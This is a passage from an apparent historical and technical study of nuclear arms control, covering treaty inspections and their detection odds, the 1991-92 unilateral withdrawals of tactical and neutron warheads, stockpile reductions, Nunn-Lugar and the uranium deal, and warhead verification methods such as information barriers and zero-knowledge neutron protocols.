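Between 2011 and early 2020 the two countries carried out 328 of these inspections. Each side was allowed 18 a year, which comes to 324 for both over nine full years, so they used practically every visit they were allowed. By early 2023 they had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, about six a day, reporting events such as a missile leaving a factory or a bomber moving to another base. The notifications also helped inspectors notice a missile that was out of place, because they knew where each numbered missile was supposed to be.

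### What ten random checks can find

A side that inspected ten missiles a year would leave hundreds unexamined. How useful these inspections were depends on how many missiles a cheater would have to load illegally.

Take a force of 400 missiles, and suppose that 40 of them secretly carry one extra warhead. The inspectors check ten different missiles at random. The chance that the first is clean is 360/400. If it is, 359 of the remaining 399 are clean, so the chance for the second is 359/399, and so on. The chance of finding at least one violation is

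1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 351/391) = 0.66,

or about 66 per cent. If only four missiles carry an extra warhead, the same calculation starts with 396/400 and gives about 10 per cent. The table extends this to other numbers, and to three years of checks in which the cheating continues and the inspectors make a fresh selection each year.

| Missiles with an extra warhead, out of 400 | Chance of detection in one year | Chance of detection in three years |
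|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% |
| 40 | 66% | 96% |
| 200 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A government that cheated would keep its advantage only until the other side found out, because the other side could then load more warheads of its own. Suppose the penalty for being caught is equivalent to losing 30 warheads. With four illegal warheads and a 10 percent chance of being caught within a year, the average result is a gain of 4 × 0.90 − 30 × 0.10 = 0.6 warheads. With 40 illegal warheads and a 66 percent chance, it is 40 × 0.34 − 30 × 0.66 = −6.2, a loss. The value of 30 is invented. A government that feared the treaty's collapse would set it much higher, and then even the small violation would not be worthwhile. As the assumed penalty rises, the larger violation stops being worthwhile before the smaller one.

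Ten checks therefore give little protection against four extra warheads, but four would add less than 0.3 per cent to a force of 1,550. An extra 200 warheads spread over 200 missiles would be almost impossible to hide for a year. Under a much lower limit, random checks at this rate would not be enough.

A careful cheater would put the extra warheads on as few missiles as possible. Loading 40 of them two at a time on 20 missiles would reduce the chance of detection in the first year from 66 to 40 per cent. The number of warheads that fit on a missile limits this tactic. The calculation assumes that inspectors use all ten Type One visits on this force, but they had to divide them among missile, submarine and bomber bases. But if satellites or spies had noticed unusual activity at one base, inspectors could improve their odds by going there.

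The odds also depended on the visits continuing. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Each side could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but neither could inspect the other's missiles to check how many warheads they carried.

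## Withdrawals without a treaty and the end of the neutron warheads, 1991 to the 2000s

START I, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited only long-range weapons. No treaty covered the nuclear shells, depth charges, bombs and short-range missile warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union kept for use in battle, including the American neutron warheads. By the end of January 1992, Washington and Moscow had promised to destroy or withdraw most of these weapons, without negotiating a text or arranging inspections.

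### The offer and the replies

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, but it left the central government so weak that most of the fifteen Soviet republics soon declared independence. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on television. He ordered the destruction of every American nuclear artillery shell and short-range ballistic missile warhead worldwide (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He also removed tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The United States would destroy many of these naval weapons and store the rest.

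Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same and named the weapons he meant, including nuclear land mines and nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles, neither of which the United States still had. This was far more specific than the "restraint" Carter had asked for in 1978. Bush also went ahead without waiting for an answer. According to Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, only the proposals for talks and for a formal agreement on long-range missiles required reciprocity.

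Koch writes that letters from Bush reached selected allied heads of government on the morning of the announcement and that he then telephoned several of them, which left no time for detailed consultation. Carter had spent months asking European governments to commit themselves to the neutron bomb, but Bush was withdrawing weapons, so he did not need any parliament to accept them.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days after the address. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended the pledges on 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved.

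| Short-range weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and ground-launched missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Confirms, and ends production |
| Nuclear land mines | Has none | Destroy all | Confirms, and ends production |
| Air-defence missile warheads | Has none | Store centrally, destroy some | Destroy half |
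| Naval weapons | Withdraw all, destroy many | Withdraw all, destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Bombs for other short-range aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Offers to store them if Washington does | Destroy half, repeats the offer |

Both leaders also took long-range weapons off alert. Bush did so with American bombers and the missiles that START I was due to remove, and Gorbachev with Soviet bombers and 503 intercontinental missiles. Bush's proposal to abolish land-based missiles with multiple warheads led to START II, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in January 1993 but that never took effect.

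### Why there was no time for a treaty

The INF Treaty was signed six years after Reagan's first offer, and Bush described START I as almost a decade's work. NATO had planned to propose talks on removing nuclear artillery from Europe, but Bush argued that starting them "would only perpetuate these systems", because the weapons would stay in place during the talks. Negotiators would have needed a way to count shells inside guarded vaults, which neither side had let the other enter. The Soviet Union broke up three months after the address, so the talks would soon have lost one of their two parties.

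The shells were also the weapons most likely to go missing in a collapsing state. An intercontinental missile is useless without its silo and launch crew. The American W79 shell weighed 200 pounds and was less than four feet long, and the Soviet army had comparable weapons in several republics that were about to become independent. Bush said he did not think the coup had put Americans at greater risk of nuclear attack, but he offered Moscow help with storing, guarding and dismantling its warheads.

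The Soviet army had already begun withdrawing short-range warheads from Eastern Europe and the more troubled republics. In December 1991 the leaders of the new states agreed that the rest would go to Russia by 1 July 1992. Ukraine stopped the transfers in March, complaining that it had no assurance that Russia was destroying the warheads, then let them resume. The last short-range warheads left Ukraine in early May. Long-range warheads remained in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus for up to four more years.

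### What each side carried out

On 2 July 1992 Bush reported that the American withdrawals were complete (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). The United States had brought the weapons back from Europe and South Korea and taken them off its ships, but destroying them took much longer.

In 2000 Russia's foreign minister told a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members that Russia had destroyed a third of its naval short-range warheads and half of those for air-defence missiles and aircraft, and had nearly finished destroying the ground-launched ones. Outsiders could not check this because Russia had never declared how many short-range warheads it started with, and Western estimates for 1991 ran from about 12,000 to more than 20,000. The fractions therefore did not show how many warheads remained. Destroying half of the air-defence warheads, for example, would have left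 1,500 if Russia had started with 3,000, but 3,000 if it had started with 6,000.

There is therefore stronger evidence that Russia withdrew the warheads as pledged than that it stored or dismantled them as pledged. The governments of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could see warheads leaving their territory, and NATO could watch Soviet units leave Germany. Only Russia's own statements describe what happened afterwards at its storage sites and dismantlement plants. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons, and Russia replied that the initiatives had been a gesture of goodwill and created no obligations.

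Moscow was legally right. Bush had also left room to return the weapons to ships, since he promised only that "under normal circumstances, our ships will not carry tactical nuclear weapons". The navy kept nuclear cruise missiles in storage until the 2010s. In 2023 Congress ordered it to field a new one by 2034, and no agreement prohibits this.

Even so, the initiatives removed more short-range weapons in a year than any negotiation had in the previous forty years. Interest in the initiatives revived as the treaties weakened. Sokov and Potter reassessed them in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018), when New START looked unlikely to be extended and the INF Treaty seemed close to collapse.

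### The last Lance warheads and artillery shells

Bush's order covered about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 Lance warheads by the Pentagon's count. Neutron weapons were a minority of the warheads involved. The United States had built about 1,280 warheads for Lance, including 380 neutron weapons, and 550 W79 shells, including 325 with a neutron option. The army had retired them all by the end of 1992.

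American government documents show that workers were still dismantling W79s after August 2002, when secondary accounts often say they took apart the last one. *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending January 3, 2003* (White, 2003), a memo by a resident safety inspector at the Texas plant where the United States dismantles its warheads, describes W79 work still in progress. Technicians had reached a step that required them to swipe a cover for contamination, but there was no cover because the special procedure they were following had left out the instruction to install it. Without the cover, maintenance workers entering the room would have had no visible warning of the state of the half-dismantled weapon.

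On 12 December 2003 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains and dismantles American warheads, held a ceremony at the plant. The press release from NNSA (2003) dates the dismantlement of the last W79 shell to "earlier this year", twelve years after Bush's order. The plant had fitted this work in over the years "as scheduling permitted", according to NNSA. The release does not state whether the last shell was one of the 325 with a neutron option, so the plant may have dismantled the last neutron version somewhat earlier.

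The W70 has two end dates because two plants took it apart. The last W70 stopped being a weapon in February 1996, the date most accounts give, when Pantex separated its explosives from its nuclear parts. The uranium parts then went to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. ExchangeMonitor's *Last W70 Warhead Dismantled* (2014) reports NNSA's announcement that Y-12 had finished dismantling them. The article is dated March 2014, but Air & Space Forces Magazine described the same announcement as a week old just before a ceremony for another weapon, the B53 bomb, on 25 October 2011, so Y-12 had finished by then.

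### The French and Chinese programmes

Two other countries developed neutron weapons but, as far as is publicly known, did not deploy them. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing announced in June 1980 that France had tested one. His successor, François Mitterrand, let the work continue, and the French army wanted the option of a neutron warhead for its new short-range missile, the Hadès. The government decided in the 1980s not to produce the neutron warhead and gave the Hadès an ordinary nuclear one. The missile could reach little except Germany from French soil, and Mitterrand put the first thirty in storage after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. France destroyed the last of the missiles in 1997.

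China began work on a neutron bomb in 1977, the year the American weapon became famous, and tested a successful design in 1988. Its obvious use was against Soviet tanks crossing the northern border, but by then Beijing and Moscow were repairing relations. China revealed in July 1999 that it had mastered the technology, after a committee of the US Congress accused it of stealing American designs. It presented the weapon as proof of its scientists' ability and gave no sign that its army had any neutron warheads.

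Scientists in both France and China finished designing a neutron warhead, but their governments then found no pressing use for it. Neither country had promised to forgo the weapon, and France stopped while several hundred American neutron warheads were in storage. Public distaste may have influenced the French decision, but it is unlikely to have influenced China's, because China kept its programme secret.

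### Was this tacit restraint?

Scharre and Lamberth's view that the neutron bomb was a case of tacit restraint has some merit. Between April 1978 and August 1981, both superpowers could build the weapon, but neither assembled a complete one. Brezhnev told visiting American senators in November 1978 that the Soviet Union had tested a neutron device but had not started production. No army is known to have battlefield neutron weapons today.

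Reagan ordered the warheads in 1981 because he wanted them, not in response to a Soviet breach, and there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union then built its own for use against troops. If each side had been holding back because of the other, American production should have followed a Soviet breach or provoked Soviet production. The Soviet Union had little need for a weapon against tanks, so it lost almost nothing by abstaining, whatever the Americans did.

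Protest had a smaller effect. It kept the warheads out of West Germany but did not stop the United States from building them.

The way the warheads were finally withdrawn points to a different explanation. Bush's address of September 1991 never mentions neutron weapons. His order applied equally to every nuclear shell and every Lance warhead, neutron or ordinary. A government that objected to killing with neutrons would have scrapped the neutron versions and kept the ordinary ones.

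The reason Bush gave in the address was that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with little or no warning was "no longer a realistic threat". The weapons' short range had become a liability. Lance could reach only 75 miles and the howitzer far less, so once Germany reunified in October 1990, a missile or shell fired eastwards from the old border between its two halves would have exploded in Germany. Bush had already cancelled the successor to Lance and the new 155-millimetre shell in 1990. The W79 also had a safety problem. A computer simulation in 1988 suggested that an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive could cause a nuclear explosion under some conditions, and underground tests the following winter confirmed this.

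The loss of purpose does not fully explain the withdrawals, because the United States kept nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe even though they too had been meant for war with the Warsaw Pact. Aircraft could reach targets far beyond Germany, and the bombs reassured allies who wanted some American nuclear weapons to stay, whereas the short-range weapons that Washington withdrew had become a burden.

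The episode is therefore good evidence that governments can quickly get rid of weapons they no longer want, and that parallel pledges suit this task, but it offers little evidence that they will forgo a weapon they do want. Governments now buying autonomous weapons are more like NATO in 1978 than in 1991, because they still expect to fight the kind of war the weapons are for.

### Stockpiles from the peak to 2026

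The withdrawals were part of a much larger fall in nuclear stockpiles. The American figures below for the peak and for 1991 are declassified government numbers. The others are outside estimates, mainly by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Warheads in military stockpiles | Peak | 1991 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,255 (1967) | 19,008 | about 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | about 40,000 (1986) | about 29,000 to 35,000 | about 4,400 |
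| World | about 64,000 (1986) | about 49,000 to 55,000 | about 9,700 |

The United States and Russia have each cut their stockpiles by almost nine-tenths from their peaks. Together they still own more than four-fifths of the world's stockpiled warheads.

These numbers leave out retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. With those included, the world total was about 70,000 in 1986 and is about 12,000 now. Retirement is an administrative step in which the armed forces remove a warhead from the stockpile and hand it over to NNSA, which stores it until a plant is ready to dismantle it. NNSA planned to dismantle all the warheads retired by 2009 no later than 2022, so some could wait thirteen years or more.

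In the year after Bush's address, the United States retired warheads much faster than it dismantled them. Between September 1991 and September 1992 the American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads to 13,708, a drop of 5,300. According to *Dismantling the Bomb and Managing the Nuclear Materials*, a study by OTA, the technical advisory office of the US Congress, Pantex dismantled 1,274 warheads in fiscal year 1992, down from 1,546 the year before. The backlog of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement therefore grew by about 4,000. One reviewer of the study, a retired Energy Department manager, worried that the department was pressing ahead under old policies because nobody had written new ones.

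Dismantlement does not destroy the plutonium either. The core of each warhead, called the pit, usually stays at Pantex in a container. According to White's memo of January 2003, the plant had by then moved nearly half of its outstanding pits into better containers. A country with stored pits could build new warheads from them faster than it could make fresh plutonium, although it would need months or years and a working assembly plant.

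### How much of the fall was due to treaties

According to official figures, the American stockpile fell by 27,507 warheads between 1967 and September 2023, the date of the latest figure.

| Period | Stockpile at start and end | Fall | Share of total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1989 | 31,255 to 22,217 | 9,038 | 33% |
| 1989–1991 | 22,217 to 19,008 | 3,209 | 12% |
| 1991–1994 | 19,008 to 10,979 | 8,029 | 29% |
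| 1994–2003 | 10,979 to 10,027 | 952 | 3% |
| 2003–2007 | 10,027 to 5,709 | 4,318 | 16% |
| 2007–2023 | 5,709 to 3,748 | 1,961 | 7% |

The first third of the reduction came during the Cold War, when no treaty limited the warhead stockpile. The armed forces retired thousands of old bombs, shells and air-defence warheads, partly because more accurate missiles needed fewer and smaller warheads. The steepest fall, from 1991 to 1994, followed Bush's unilateral orders and the end of the Soviet threat, and came before START I was in force.

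START I took effect in December 1994 and gave both sides seven years to reach its limits. From 1994 to 2003 the American stockpile fell by only 952 warheads. The treaty limited deployed long-range weapons, and the United States put many of the warheads it removed into storage as insurance against a change in Moscow. The next large drop came after President George W. Bush decided in 2004 to cut the stockpile nearly in half. The 2002 treaty then in force covered only deployed strategic warheads and did not require this cut.

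Besides describing the work on the W79, White's memo reports that officials were seeking approval to examine the W84, the warhead for the American ground-launched cruise missiles that the INF Treaty had abolished. In January 2003 nearly all the neutron shells were gone, although no treaty had ever covered them, while W84 warheads were still awaiting routine checks twelve years after the treaty had eliminated their missiles.

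Treaties contributed more than the 3 per cent figure for 1994 to 2003 suggests. A warhead has little use without a missile, so treaties that eliminated missiles made it easier to retire warheads later. American officials already knew in 1991 roughly what START I would require and could plan for it. Inspections also gave each government, as it made its own cuts, some confidence that the other was not rebuilding. But if the Cold War had continued, it is hard to imagine either side making cuts on this scale, even with a treaty. The political change probably mattered most. Unilateral decisions turned it into warhead reductions, and the treaties mainly restrained the long-range forces that both sides wanted to keep.

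The same calculation is impossible for Russia, which has never published yearly figures. Its stockpile fell by more than the American one. Russia had less choice, because Soviet warheads needed replacing more often than American ones and in the 1990s the government could hardly pay its soldiers.

### Paying for Soviet disarmament

Because Russia was short of money, the United States paid for part of the work. In late 1991 Senator Sam Nunn, who had led the neutron bomb's supporters in 1978, and Senator Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme, formally Cooperative Threat Reduction, ran in Russia for two decades. It paid contractors to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines and blow up silos. It also supplied armoured blankets and secure railway wagons for moving warheads, and helped Ukraine,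 Kazakhstan and Belarus get rid of the long-range weapons they had inherited. The last warheads left Belarus in November 1996.

By its own count, the programme had "deactivated" more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroyed more than 900 intercontinental missiles by 2013. It counted a warhead as deactivated once it had come off its missile or left one of the other republics. American officials could watch the missile destruction they had paid for, which gave them good evidence about delivery vehicles. Russia dismantled the warheads in closed plants and did not let Americans watch.

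In February 1993 the United States and Russia agreed that Russia would turn 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into reactor fuel over twenty years and sell it to an American company. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. For much of that period, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

Weapons uranium is around 90 per cent uranium-235, while power reactors use fuel of between 3 and 5 per cent. Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with uranium of about 1.5 per cent. One kilogram of the first and 28 of the second gives 29 kilograms at

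(1 × 90 + 28 × 1.5) / 29 = 4.6 per cent.

Blended this way, 500 tonnes of weapons uranium makes about 14,500 tonnes of fuel, very close to the amount Russia delivered. Nobody can make a bomb from this fuel without enriching it again, and most of it has since been used in reactors. The uranium sale was therefore far harder to reverse than withdrawing warheads to storage.

Both governments describe the 500 tonnes as the equivalent of 20,000 warheads. They reach this number by dividing 500,000 kilograms by 25 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, so it does not show how many weapons Russia dismantled. Russia also kept several hundred tonnes of highly enriched uranium outside the deal.

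American monitors visited the Russian plants several times a year. They measured the enrichment of the metal before it went into the furnace and installed instruments on the pipes where the mixing took place, so they could be fairly sure that weapons-grade uranium was going in and reactor fuel was coming out. But the metal reached them as shavings, because its original shape was secret. They could not trace a container of shavings to a particular warhead, or show that it had come from a warhead at all.

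## Checking a warhead without learning its design, 1989 to 2026

American monitors could not link the uranium shavings in Russian plants to particular warheads because nobody had let them measure the warheads first. A warhead arrives at a dismantlement plant in a closed container, and a state could put something else inside and keep the weapon. To rule this out, an inspector has to measure the contents. But a detailed measurement can show how much plutonium a warhead contains and how it is arranged, which could help another country build a smaller or more powerful bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, so they cannot give such data to an international agency. New START avoided the problem because its inspectors only had to count covered warheads.

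### A Soviet warhead in the Black Sea

In 1989 the START I negotiators could not agree on nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships. These missiles are small, and the nuclear version often looks identical to the conventional one. The Soviet Union wanted a limit and said that inspectors could verify it. The United States, which was ahead in these missiles, said that inspectors could not, and its navy did not want Soviet officials on its ships, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990). To support its claim, the Soviet government invited the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to try to detect a real warhead.

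On 5 July 1989 the group's scientists boarded the cruiser Slava off Yalta. They put a germanium detector on a launch tube above the deck, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead on the missile inside. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a germanium detector measures precisely enough to tell one isotope from another. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit. By adding setup and calibration periods, the team collected data for about 24 minutes.

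In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported that their detector registered 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 above an empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. They identified both uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimated that they could have done so from about four metres. A thick layer of tungsten inside the tube would have hidden the warhead, though inspectors could have checked for the tungsten.

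Neutrons were detectable from farther away. Two Soviet helicopters flew past the ship, one at about 30 metres and the other at nearly 80, and both located the warhead. At the greater distance the signal was 2.9 neutrons a second above background, just over the detection threshold of 2.7. Two other Soviet detectors, mounted on trucks, missed the warhead. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, disclosed that the Soviet navy had already used the helicopter system to find nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979.

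Scientists disagreed about how much the gamma rays had revealed. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead and found that any plutonium mass from 3 to 6 kilograms fitted the data. They concluded that measurements of under an hour at a few points could not reveal sensitive design details. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore had worked out the general type of weapon by comparing the data with a library of American designs, though he did not think this harmed Soviet security. The published analysis also found traces of uranium-232 in the warhead, which showed that the Soviet Union made bomb uranium from used reactor fuel, since uranium-232 forms in reactors. Someone who already knows how bombs work can learn more from a measurement, and the people most likely to inspect Russian warheads are American experts.

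The experiment did not change American policy. Cochran afterward wrote to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggesting that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, Bush ordered almost exactly this without verification.

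### Red and green lights

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to design inspections for plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. A state would choose what material to submit but could not withdraw it later. The material could keep the secret shapes it had inside a warhead, because converting it all to ordinary forms first might have taken decades.

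The three parties reviewed every measurement method they could think of and, according to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose to put the instruments behind an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no. The detectors and a computer sit inside a shielded enclosure. The computer compares each result with an agreed threshold and switches on a green or red light outside.

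The lights show whether the object has the agreed properties, called attributes. A container had to hold plutonium, there had to be more than a certain mass of it, and it had to be weapons grade, which meant less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239.

Attributes are simple to agree on, but a host who knows the thresholds can fill containers with just enough material to pass. If the minimum is 2 kilograms and each warhead contains 4, a host with 100 warheads could put 2.1 kilograms in each of 100 containers, pass every check, and keep 190 kilograms, enough for 47 new warheads. The Trilateral Initiative could accept this because it did not try to prove that the objects came from warheads. It had considered doing so but decided that this would raise much greater security concerns.

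The Trilateral Initiative also had a looser standard of accuracy than ordinary safeguards. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the working group planned its checks to detect the diversion of about 1 per cent of the monitored material. In a separate agreement in 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. One per cent of 34 tonnes is 340 kilograms, more than 40 times the IAEA's significant quantity. That much plutonium would matter far less to a country with thousands of bombs than to a country with none.

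By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost settled a model agreement for the inspections, but both then lost interest. The new Bush administration rejected a disarmament agenda from 2000 that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less keen on the initiative than its predecessor. The separate plutonium agreement had already drawn attention away, and nobody had decided who would pay for the inspections. In 2002 the two governments declared the initiative a success and closed it.

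Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, blames politics, and the working group's final report found no technical obstacle. That finding was somewhat optimistic. A year earlier, Shea had called authentication, which meant making sure the instrument's readings were genuine, the agency's most challenging task. The first complete Russian-built instrument was not ready until 2009.

### An instrument that both sides must trust

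The host has to be sure that the instrument leaks no secrets, which specialists call certification, and the inspector has to be sure that its lights show the true result, which they call authentication. These requirements conflict because the host will normally insist on building and keeping the instrument, and could then tamper with it. If the inspectors supplied it, the host would worry about a hidden transmitter or memory. Baker expects treaties on AI chips to need inspection methods that are similarly private and secure.

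A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built the instrument that the Trilateral Initiative had planned, working under an American contract, and demonstrated it in June 2009, as Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe in *AVNG System Demonstration*. The American observers were not allowed into the demonstration room, so they followed the work by telephone from a conference room elsewhere on the site and watched a video of it in the afternoon. To make sure that the video was not an old recording, they asked the operators during the call to smile and wave at the camera, and each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in it.

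The instrument displayed only the lights in its secure mode, but its open mode, for samples that were not secret, also displayed the full data. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium correctly got three green lights. All the other samples, including an imitation that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, also produced the correct pattern.

Open tests prove little if a cheater can program the instrument to detect them and give correct results only then. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the designers dealt with this. One computer had information on whether the sample was secret, and another did the measuring. Data could pass from the measuring computer to the first but not back, so the measuring computer had to process every sample the same way. The observers still had to trust that the machine in Sarov matched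 the drawings.

Choosing instruments at random can reduce the inspectors' need to trust the host. Suppose the host builds ten identical instruments. The inspectors randomly pick one to measure the warhead and four others to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the one that measured the warhead, along with any secrets it holds. If the host has altered one instrument, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it on the warhead. Altering two doubles that chance, but in 4 cases out of 9 the inspectors will then take the other altered one home. The chance that they use an altered instrument on the warhead and take none home is therefore 0.2 × 5/9, or about 11 per cent, and it falls if the host alters more.

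The calculation assumes that the inspectors will recognise an altered instrument when they take it apart. They may miss alterations to modern electronics, because a chip can have millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show. Some researchers have therefore proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are large enough to inspect.

### Matching a warhead to a template

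Under a treaty that required states to destroy warheads, inspectors would need to establish that an object is a particular type of warhead with nothing missing. They would compare it with a template, either a genuine warhead of the same type or a recorded measurement of one. Removing half the plutonium would change the result of this comparison even if the remaining half still passed an attribute test. The INF inspectors had used a very crude template when they compared neutron readings from SS-25 canisters with a benchmark.

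The obvious way to defeat a template is to supply a false one. If the reference warhead is a dummy, identical dummies will match it. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review, that matching objects could all be equivalent to empty containers. The usual remedy is for inspectors to choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on duty, since a country is unlikely to fill its working missiles with dummies. They then have to guard that warhead with seals and cameras for as long as they need it.

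A template also requires a far more detailed measurement than an attribute does, so there are more secrets to protect. In 2012 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research proposed a way to avoid recording the secrets. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where one party can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

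Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags of, say, 37 marbles each and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number without telling him what it is. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks that nine pairs of his choice match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, which already held 512 marbles each. Bob counts 549 in both and concludes that the bags were equal, but he cannot work out how many marbles each bag held because he never learned how many were already in the buckets.

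### A flat result

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes the version for warheads. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a bank of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics to tamper with, and they keep their bubbles, so a second exposure adds to the first. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each tube to just enough neutrons to cancel out the picture.

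Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles, the number a tube would collect with nothing in the beam. If the host knows that 300 will form in the tube behind the thickest part of the warhead, it preloads that tube with 700. The table uses invented numbers for three tubes. In the fake warhead, a less dense metal has replaced part of the core.

| Position of tube | Preload | Added by genuine warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
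|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the core | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| Behind the outer layers | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Near the edge | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives a total of 1,000 everywhere, a number the inspector already knew, so the result contains no picture of the warhead. In practice the totals would vary randomly, typically by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The fake's total of 1,120 is off by 120, almost four times the typical variation, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

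The host could try to cheat by preloading the first tube with 580 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must bring two sets of tubes, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under inspection. If the inspector used the set prepared for the fake on the reference warhead, the first tube would show 580 + 300 = 880. A host who brings one honest set and one dishonest set has an even chance that the inspector will use each on the object it was prepared for. The chance of this happening in all five of five rounds, with new tubes each time, is 1 in 32.

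Computer simulations in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, supported the idea. They modelled a test object whose tungsten rings had been replaced with lead. Readings from 60 to 65 tubes were enough to keep the chance of missing the swap below 1 per cent, if the inspectors accepted a false alarm on 5 per cent of genuine objects and tested those again.

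The method protects secrets only when the items match and everything works. Any total other than 1,000 reveals something about the preload, and therefore about the warhead. This discourages cheating, but honest mistakes leak information too. Marleau and colleagues point out that a slightly misplaced warhead would show up as outlines in the result, and that if the neutron source failed completely, the tubes would show the whole preload. Small errors in the same direction could add up to a picture over many inspections. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trusted it, and that test would leak information as well. Shuffling the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles would remove most of the picture, though the spread of the counts might still reveal something.

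Marleau and colleagues saw no way to avoid having a trusted reference warhead at every inspection. They thought the inspector's last-minute choice could also strengthen inspections that used other kinds of detector.

### Tests on steel cubes and uranium plates

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the method with real neutrons at Princeton. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead, with seven bubble detectors behind it. The researchers compared this pattern with one identical pattern and four altered ones, adding up ten exposures of each to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

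The identical pattern gave a flat result within the expected noise. Three of the altered patterns, including one with a single steel cube missing, were clearly different. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube had replaced a steel one, deviated by an amount that a genuine item would reach by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have caught it with a rejection threshold of 5 per cent but missed it with one of 1 per cent. More bubbles or repeated tests would make such a substitution easier to detect. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one angle and one neutron energy, so it confirmed the principle but did not show how well the method would work on a bomb.

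Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds of escaping detection with larger batches. Suppose a host presents nine fakes along with the reference warhead, and prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so the set prepared for the reference reaches it one time in ten. If the test also misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host escapes detection with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. They thought these odds might be enough to deter cheating.

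Newer work has returned to electronics but made them simple enough to check. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a device with no software from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to X-ray or cut open. A generator fires a pulse of neutrons at the object, and the slower ones reach the detector later. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, which leaves gaps at particular arrival times. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows, discards the rest, and shows the count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the full signal.

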